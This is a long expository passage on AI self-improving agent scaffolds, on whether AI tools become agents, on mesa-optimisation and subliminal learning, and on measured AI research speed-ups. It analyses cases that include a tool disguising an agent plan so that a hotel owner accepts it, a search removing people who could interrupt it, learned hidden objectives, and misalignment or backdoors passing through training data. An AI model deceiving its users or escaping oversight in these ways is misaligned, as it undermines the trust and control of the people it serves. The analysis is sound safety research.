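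To find out how much the agent's changes to itself helped, Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the search with the original agent writing every change. The resulting agents reached 39% on SWE-bench, so well over half of the gain did not depend on the agent becoming better at improving itself. The remaining 11 points are evidence that improvements can build on one another, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because a full search was too expensive to repeat many times. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the comparison search cost about $10,000.

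The search may also have found scaffolds that suit the benchmark. It used SWE-bench tasks to help choose the winning agent, and o1 saw the hidden tests for the tasks it was advising on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no memorised answers. The SWE-bench scaffold also doubled the score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, but the Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only to 24.5%.

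The agent could change its prompts, tools and way of working, but not the weights of any model, the tests, or the rules for choosing which agent to build on.

### Hyperagents

In every round of the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 used the same fixed prompts to decide what to look for. People had written those prompts with coding in mind, which is a handicap outside coding. Getting better at judging research papers doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its scaffold, as getting better at programming does.

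In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself. The researchers kept the archive from the earlier system and ran each method five times.

On the full Polyglot test, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% after 80 rounds, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On a more novel test, predicting which papers leading AI conferences had accepted, the score rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

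The hyperagents also wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, as GPT-4 did in Eureka. They practised on making it walk forward, then had to write a new function to make it raise its body as high as possible. The best agents nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump. The score on this test rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from simply rewarding the robot's height.

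Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The original meta agent typically made no progress in 50 rounds. The transferred hyperagents went from 0 to 63%, and nearly all of the benefit remained when the researchers transferred only the meta agent. That meta agent had added a tracker that compared scores over time and a memory of what had worked. Neither is specific to papers or robots, so both were useful for grading.

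This is evidence that a system can become better at improving its own scaffold, but it does not show that each improvement speeds up the next. When the search ran for 200 rounds with the meta agent free to change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. Their system could not change the model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which hyperagent to build on.

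### Scaffold search in 2026

By 2026, many researchers were working on improving scaffolds, which they usually call harness optimisation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a search in which a model may rewrite the scaffold but not change the model that uses it, the number of steps or the program that checks the answers. The best scaffold kept the original prompts and loop. One addition warned the agent when it was about to submit an empty answer, much like the check that the Darwin Gödel Machine found. Scaffolds often seem to improve by catching avoidable mistakes.

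Some newer systems also restrict the search so that the agent cannot cheat. The agent in *AutoSaddler* (2026) can edit prompts, tools and the code between them, but cannot access the benchmark data or the code that scores it. *HarnessCompass* (2026) limits which parts of the scaffold an agent may edit, so that the changes remain useful for other tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study by a group led by Wang, different from the one behind *Agent World Model*, that found limited gains on tasks left out of the search. If the search and the final test share tasks, the improvement will look larger than it is.

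The process is also becoming easier to use. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a person approves the first version of a scaffold, and a model then tests and rewrites it without further approval. A developer can start this by typing a single command and choosing the number of rounds. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent named Live-SWE-Agent goes further and changes its own tools while working on a task.

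*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well coding agents improve other agents. The paper treats this as different from ordinary programming because a scaffold mixes fixed code with a model whose replies vary between runs. A programmer can confirm a fix to a calculator by checking its answer, but one successful run of a scaffold may be due to chance.

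Most of these systems use an agent to write the scaffold, and a tool-only rule might prohibit that. STOP and *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* suggest that an advisory tool could do much of the same work, though more slowly if a person had to run every test by hand.

### Better scaffolds and better models

A higher score does not show whether a scaffold has given an agent new abilities or has only made it more reliable. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two by letting the agent try each task many times. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and there are $N$ tasks, then the proportion that it can expect to solve at least once in $k$ attempts is

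$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it has. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving each task scores 10% on a single attempt but more than 99% after 64. If a scaffold improves only the single-attempt score, it has made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve, which Kim and colleagues call elicitation. If the score after many attempts also rises, the scaffold has helped the model solve new tasks, which they call expansion.

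In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads earlier scaffolds, their scores and records of their runs before writing a new one. On a test of predicting the charges in legal cases, a scaffold written this way raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, by 25 points. That put it 16 points ahead of a model six times its size with the original scaffold. With 11 attempts each, the larger model overtook it, and with 64 attempts the new scaffold raised the smaller model's score by only 3 points. The new scaffold mostly drew out ability the smaller model already had. With 64 attempts, the model solved 49 of the 53 cases it could solve with the original scaffold, plus 7 new ones.

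Scaffolds can do more when a task involves looking things up. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question, and it never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The new scaffold, using the same model weights, instead searched for the name it had just found. It reached the right page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

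Scaffolds helped less on hard tasks. On the hardest of these look-up questions, no scaffold that Kim and colleagues selected enabled a model with 8 billion weights to beat one with 32 billion. After 128 attempts, the smaller model had solved 71% to 73% of them with the new scaffolds, and the larger model 78%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would make the gap only two or three questions. But all 40 scaffolds from one search left the smaller model behind the larger one on the hard questions. Across all the tests, using a stronger model or giving the same model more time to reason improved results on hard tasks more than a better scaffold did.

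In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also compared the original scaffold with the best one they had found, running each with several different models.

| Test | Model | Original scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
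| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that their scaffolds work across models. The SWE-bench results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the original scaffold, but much better with the new one, so a poor scaffold can hide a model's abilities. The Polyglot results are evidence against their conclusion. Replacing o3-mini with either Claude model while keeping the original scaffold raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of searching for a better scaffold had. Switching the Claude models to the new scaffold then added only about one point.

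The SWE-bench results are probably more worrying for an advocate of tools. They suggest that someone could develop a scaffold with one model and reuse it with a better one, without further work. Releasing an improved tool would then also improve every agent that people build by putting it in a loop. If performance on hard tasks depends mainly on the model, as Kim and colleagues found, the tool's developer has supplied the part that matters most for difficult work such as AI research.

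None of these searches changed the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but they left this out because of the computing power and complexity involved. A simpler option would be for a developer to train a model on records of an agent's successful attempts. Kim and colleagues point out that even rare successes on tasks that were previously out of reach could be useful for this training. The 122 correct answers about *Blow Out* could teach a model to search for the name it has just found without a scaffold telling it to. A scaffold that only made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do would give it much less to learn.

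## Could a tool's output contain an agent that nobody asked for?

The people who wrote and searched for scaffolds set out to build agents, but someone who only wanted a plan, a program or a better model might also end up with an agent. This worry is still mostly theoretical, though some experiments now bear on it.

### Plans that put the tool in charge

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the simplest argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a short post on LessWrong. Someone asks an AI tool for the best plan for reaching a goal. A good plan makes good use of the available resources, and one of those is the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the people involved. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the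 tool gets smarter.

Suppose the hotel's owner asks how to fill more rooms this winter on a fixed budget. The tool compares running an advertisement, offering a discount for long stays, and having the model itself watch the bookings, change the prices every hour and answer enquiries by email. The last option would probably sell the most rooms, so the tool ranks it first. The tool has taken no action, and the hotel gets an agent only if the owner follows the advice.

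Armstrong added that the plan need not be so explicit. A complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into another agent. It could also lead the owner to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that she no longer really made the decisions.

One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. Someone replied that the system could simply be ranking plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. The reply seems right if an agent is something that carries out actions, since a system can rank options without acting on them, as Google Maps does. It is less convincing to someone who thinks that a system has a goal as soon as it searches for ways to reach one. Even then, a tool that ranks a hotel's plans by rooms sold may have no preference about whether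 the owner adopts any of them.

Another commenter doubted that a tool would try to deceive anyone. In the commenter's view, a tool asked for the most efficient cure for cancer might tell people to remove its restrictions and instruct it to cure cancer. It would not propose a genetic treatment that secretly made people obey it, because that would be a roundabout cure. The reply compared two plans that would each give the AI independence and resources, one described honestly and the other presented as a way of giving everyone "a hug and a pony". People would stop the first, so the second would be more likely to succeed.

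Whether a tool would choose the dishonest description depends on what it scores. Let $V(p)$ be the number of extra nights the hotel would sell if the owner carried out plan $p$, and suppose this is 300 for the discount and 900 for the agent. A tool that ranks plans by $V(p)$ puts the agent first and gains nothing by disguising it from her. Another tool might instead rank its possible answers by what would happen after the owner read them:

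$$P(\text{she accepts} \mid \text{description}) \times V(p).$$

If she would accept the discount nine times out of ten but an openly described agent only two times out of ten, the discount scores 270 and the agent 180. If she would accept the same agent nine times out of ten when it is described as "overnight pricing software", that description scores 810, the highest of the three, even though nobody told this tool to mislead her. The first tool is safer but not perfectly safe, since a plan that other people cannot easily interrupt may also sell more rooms.

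Karnofsky wanted something like the first tool. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he outlined a program that would work out a policy, print it by a fixed procedure with no aim of its own, and answer questions about the policy's consequences. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe, then carry them out by other means.

Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a plan adequately. Every plan has an enormous number of consequences, and choosing which to mention requires some model of what people care about. He imagined two ways of rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A procedure that did not account for the value of music might describe both plans identically, and one that listed every consequence would never finish.

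Chatbots fall somewhere between the two designs because they learn partly from people's ratings. But the raters usually judge the answer itself, not what happens after someone uses it.

Armstrong's argument weakens as the request gets narrower. One commenter pointed out that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the route to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that Google's engineers had narrowed the options by hand, and that doing this safely for a general AI is the hard part. Telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not help much either, because the instruction limits the tool but not the plan. Someone else argued that an AI that understood language as well as people do would also understand a request's unstated limits. Language models usually do understand them, though not reliably.

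Armstrong's argument has no experimental support. The explicit version is the easiest to catch, because the owner can read the plan and decline. A version that got past her would require a tool that predicts her reactions well and whose score depends on them.

### Programs that pursue the goal

Armstrong assumed that a tool would find the best plan. Yudkowsky had questioned this in his reply to Karnofsky, who had sketched a tool that scored every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. Route planners use search shortcuts to find a good route quickly, and the choice of shortcut affects which route they find. A general tool would likewise return a good answer that its methods could reach, so nobody can tell from the goal alone whether the answer will involve an agent.

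Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube. By his account, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new software and run it on a cluster of computers. He concluded that a tool able to beat humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its designers might then understand the tool but not the programs it wrote.

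This is a good argument that a very capable tool must write new programs, but not that those programs will be agents. The software that solved the Cube searched through sequences of moves and could do nothing else. Critics also pointed out that Karnofsky had proposed a whole range of tools, many of which would be useful without inventing anything.

A program is more likely to need a goal if it has to keep working while conditions change. Suppose the owner asks for a program that keeps the hotel as full as possible. A fixed table of prices will do until a rival hotel cuts its rates. A program that tries a price, watches the bookings and tries another will do better, and it is a weak agent, though the owner never asked for one. A thermostat controls temperature in much the same way, and nobody worries about it. The danger depends on how many actions a program can take and how good it is at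 finding new uses for them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined programmers who, instead of working out how to do a task, state what counts as success and let a powerful search find something that qualifies. The search might return a plan or a machine design that meets the criterion in a way nobody wanted, and a person who carried it out would cause the same harm as an AI that acted on it directly.

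Bostrom also thought the search itself could be dangerous. A sophisticated search process would need to plan which possibilities to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. If it were capable enough, it might find that the best plan began with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

He gave real examples of strange solutions. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation without a capacitor, which such circuits normally need. The search found a circuit that worked by acting as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that a search will exploit anything that raises the score, including things its designers had not thought of. But it is not evidence of an agent, since the circuit had no goal and the search had no plan.

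Defenders of tools have a few answers to Bostrom. A tool can describe the likely results of a person's own plan, in which case its developers can score it for accuracy rather than for any effect on the world. Many searches are also transparent. An engineer can pause an ordinary scheduling program, inspect it and work out its next step, even though she could not have guessed the final schedule. And a search cannot acquire more computers unless someone has given it a way to do so, which AlphaEvolve does not have. These answers cover most of today's search programs, but they are weaker for a search that runs inside a neural network or writes and executes code as it goes.

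Human review works fairly well on ordinary code. When Google adopted AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for its data centres, Google DeepMind saw it as an advantage that engineers could read the rule. A programmer who read the hotel's pricing program would see the loop and the command that changes the prices.

Outputs are harder to review when the reasons for them are more complicated. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone asks why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, when no human can check by reasoning how it will fold.

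Karnofsky replied that software developers had handled this problem many times. The calculations inside Google Maps would mean nothing to him, but the map on the screen lets him see what route it proposes and why. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to prove much. He cited the program that won a prize from Netflix by blending 107 algorithms to predict which films people would like. Karnofsky suspected that its builders still had ways to see why it recommended a film, and thought he might look into it.

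Testing a tool's output can sometimes replace understanding it. A laboratory can make a protein that a tool designed and see whether it works, although that is slow. Testing gives less assurance about a program that acts, because the program may encounter situations the test didn't cover.

### Goals that training produces

Training a neural network is also a search, in which a program adjusts the weights to find a model that scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the best-scoring model does its own searching. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching, even though a person optimised it to keep water in a bottle.

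"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimiser and its measure of success the base objective. If training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores during training.

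Their illustration is a maze in which every door is red. The programmers reward an agent for reaching a door:

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

During training, an agent with a different objective would score just as well:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent goes to the furniture. It still navigates mazes as well as before, which is why this kind of mistake would be worrying in a more powerful system.

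Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that spread their owners' genes, but some people now decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy would not survive close scrutiny, but evolution is still an example of a process without goals producing something that has them.

A developer could therefore train a system purely to answer questions and get one that plans, because planning helps it answer. Hubinger and colleagues call this unintended optimisation, and acknowledged in 2019 that the conditions that produce it were very poorly understood. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, argues that its training method would avoid the problem.

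Later experiments support parts of the theory. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. On a set of difficult positions, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The network was apparently looking ahead, although nobody had programmed it to.

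Neither the game-playing agents nor the chess network is an example of an agent emerging from training that rewarded only accurate answers. The game-playing agents learned something their developers didn't intend, but they were designed to be agents. The chess network learned to plan towards a goal that people had chosen.

Reading a model's answers is a poor way to catch this problem, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, and two models with different internal objectives can give the same answers on everything that resembles their training. A reviewer would have to test the model in unfamiliar situations, as Langosco's group did, or examine its internal activity, as Jenner's group did. Both methods require specialists, and neither is yet reliable for a large language model.

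### Traits that pass through training data

When a tool writes training data for another model, people can look over the data before anyone uses it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect that this kind of review would miss, which they called subliminal learning. Their experiment had three stages, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later reproduced:

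1. The researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers.
2. A program threw out any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers trained a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The group also tried a teacher that gave harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. That teacher's student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, even though the group had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The original model never gave harmful answers, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

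The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let the teacher's new weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

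$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

So the step never takes the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers and the teacher's change concerned owls. A student with a different base model has a different $J$, so the guarantee does not hold. The result does not determine how far the student will move, which varies a great deal in practice.

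Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. One of their student models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, named wolves 8.9% of the time before the training. Afterward it did so 50.4% of the time, with the correction size that produced the strongest effect and the same standard instructions in training and testing. When they tested the student without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights, and they never saw it with Meta's Llama 3.1.

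Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when developers train all the weights, but they could bring it back by penalising large changes. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a more reliable method, which biases the teacher by adjusting its internal activity instead of prompting it. This method worked without LoRA and could pass on whole phrases. The effect is therefore probably not limited to one training method, but a developer who trains all of a model's weights on another model's data is less likely to encounter it by accident.

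Favourite animals are harmless, but other traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned an arbitrary calculation from 50,000 examples, and a student picked up some of this skill from 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The title also mentions backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Harmful tendencies seem to pass less completely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that students of a misaligned teacher became more misaligned, though not as misaligned as the teacher, and that a well-behaved teacher could correct a badly behaved student.

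Data may not be the only way a preference passes from one model to another. During reinforcement learning, developers often use one model, the judge, to score the answers of another, the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found cases in which a student acquired a preference from the scores alone. It tested 48 combinations of student, judge, preference and type of task, and could not establish any transfer in many of them.

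In these experiments, models passed on preferences, skills and bad habits. An aim that a system pursues over many steps is more complicated, and a tool would have to acquire one before it could pass it on. But if a tool did have such a tendency, people who read the training data it wrote might find nothing wrong, because the numbers themselves are ordinary. Checking which model wrote the data would be more useful to a company. Using a model from a different family than the one being trained would remove most of the known risk, though companies that develop their own models have an obvious reason to use those.

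## How much have AI tools sped up AI research so far?

Most steps in building an agent involve writing code, so much of the evidence comes from programmers. Researchers have timed them on set tasks and counted the changes they make to software. More recently, AI companies have published figures about their own research staff, and an outside group has tried to measure whether one company's models are improving faster than before. Little of this evidence separates advisory use from agentic use, which makes it less useful for judging a tool-only rule that would allow only advisory use.

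The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Trials usually report the change in working time instead. If AI cuts the time for a task by a fraction $r$, the speed-up on that task is

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

A 20% cut in time therefore means the work goes 1.25 times as fast, and a speed-up below 1 means AI slowed it down.

### Early trials of advisory tools

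The first widely used coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer could accept or ignore them. In a trial published in 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant of this kind, took 55.8% less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast. The task suited the tool because many people have written similar programs and the new code did not have to fit into an existing system.

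Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google software engineers a harder task, like one they might do at work. Three AI features in Google's own programming software cut the time by about 21% (a 1.27x speed-up), though the range of uncertainty was wide. The researchers warned that the result, from summer 2024, might not apply to other tools or later years.

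Neither trial involved AI research. A researcher writing a short script to plot results is in much the same position as Peng's programmers, but one changing the software that trains a large model is closer to Google's engineers, and may gain even less from AI tools.

### The trial in which AI slowed people down

The best-known trial since then found the opposite effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their established open-source projects for an average of five years. It took 246 real tasks from these projects and randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

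The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a speed-up factor of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The result covers a mixture of advisory and agentic use. The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor can answer questions, suggest lines of code, or, in agent mode, edit files and run commands. The programmers could choose how to work.

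Sixteen people working on software they knew very well are not typical of programmers or of AI researchers. Someone who already knows which line to change may spend longer explaining the problem to a model than fixing it. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is probably the more lasting finding, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff estimating their own speed-up.

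METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but then decided that it could not trust the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It also could not reliably measure how long a task took when a programmer had several agents working at once.

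One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI but vary the model. METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

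This is one of the few trials on an AI research task, and it suggests that a better model can make a large difference. It does not measure the speed-up compared with using no AI, and METR presents it as a rough note that has had less review than its full reports.

### More code, but not as much more software

Trials cover a few hours of work, but researchers can study much longer periods using the records that programmers leave online. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 programmers with data on which AI tools they used. It compared programmers who adopted a tool with similar programmers who had not, before and after the adoption.

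One study counted commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Programmers who adopted autocomplete made 40% more of them. The cumulative gain rose to 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work more autonomously. Few studies separate the kinds of tool this way. Autocomplete is advisory, so less than a quarter of the total gain came from a tool that a tool-only rule would clearly allow. The comparison probably understates what advisory tools can do now, because autocomplete is a limited form of advice and became popular when models were weaker.

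Much of the gain did not reach software users. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the 180% rise in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work, and AI is a poor substitute for that part. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how severe this is. If $A$ is the work that AI speeds up, $H$ is the work that people do, and the two count equally, then output is

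$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If $A$ rises to 2.8 times its old level, a gain of 180%, and $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. If $A$ grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, output would have a cap whatever the weights were.

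AI tools may be able to speed up AI research more than app development. An app needs customers, who have limited time, whereas a research group can use a faster program as soon as it exists. But people still have to choose experiments and check results, and the experiments need chips.

Checking AI-written code is already a problem at some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose "2x mandate" required staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the software, rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to check.

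The company coped by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company later had to undo a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, so there was no obvious drop in quality. Pull requests written by AI still took about 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones by the same people.

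The company used AI agents on a large scale, and human review limited how much it gained from them. With advisory tools, people would have to apply every change as well as review it.

AI developers' public code shows a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of the pull requests contained traceable signs that AI had written some of the code. That is probably an underestimate, particularly for advisory use, because code copied from a chat window usually carries no label.

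### The companies' own figures

The largest numbers come from AI companies, and only they can see most of their own research. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and OpenAI published *Research acceleration* that September. OpenAI later added data up to October in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic introduced in September to track how much of its research Claude does.

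| Measure | How the company defines it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of code | Lines added to its main codebase that it can attribute to Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: code per engineer | Lines added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: staff estimate | Median answer from 130 research staff on their output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | About 4 times, March 2026 |
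| Mint, on Anthropic's index | Share of research work in which Claude does most of a task and a person supervises | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI: agent labour | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI: unaided success | Estimated share of tasks needing 4–8 hours of human work that agents complete alone | 35%, October 2026 |

These figures are all self-reported, and only the staff estimate is meant to measure a speed-up. The rest measure how much AI the companies use or how well it performs.

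Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude may write longer programs than a person would, and staff now ask for work they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic might never have made them without Claude.

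Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses the eightfold figure in a LessWrong post. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every unit of coding needs a fixed amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that extra code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code is worth less. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

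The staff estimate has the weakness that METR's 2025 trial exposed, and Anthropic says the true figure was probably somewhat below four. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, citing its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, with no human involvement. By this rating, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was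 at AL5.

The level below, AL3, matters as much for a tool-only rule. At that level, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. If the ratings are right, purely advisory use now accounts for less than a tenth of Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic has an interest in the index's results, and its own model supplied the ratings.

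OpenAI doesn't give a figure for the speed-up. It reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but adds that its computing power had also grown. Its agents improved at the tasks researchers gave them, though more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these individual measures improve.

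Technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's September data showed little improvement on real research tasks. The October figures are hard to reconcile with that. Between March and October, agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results were uneven, with agents succeeding alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

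### Are the models improving faster?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

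METR spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, studied data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

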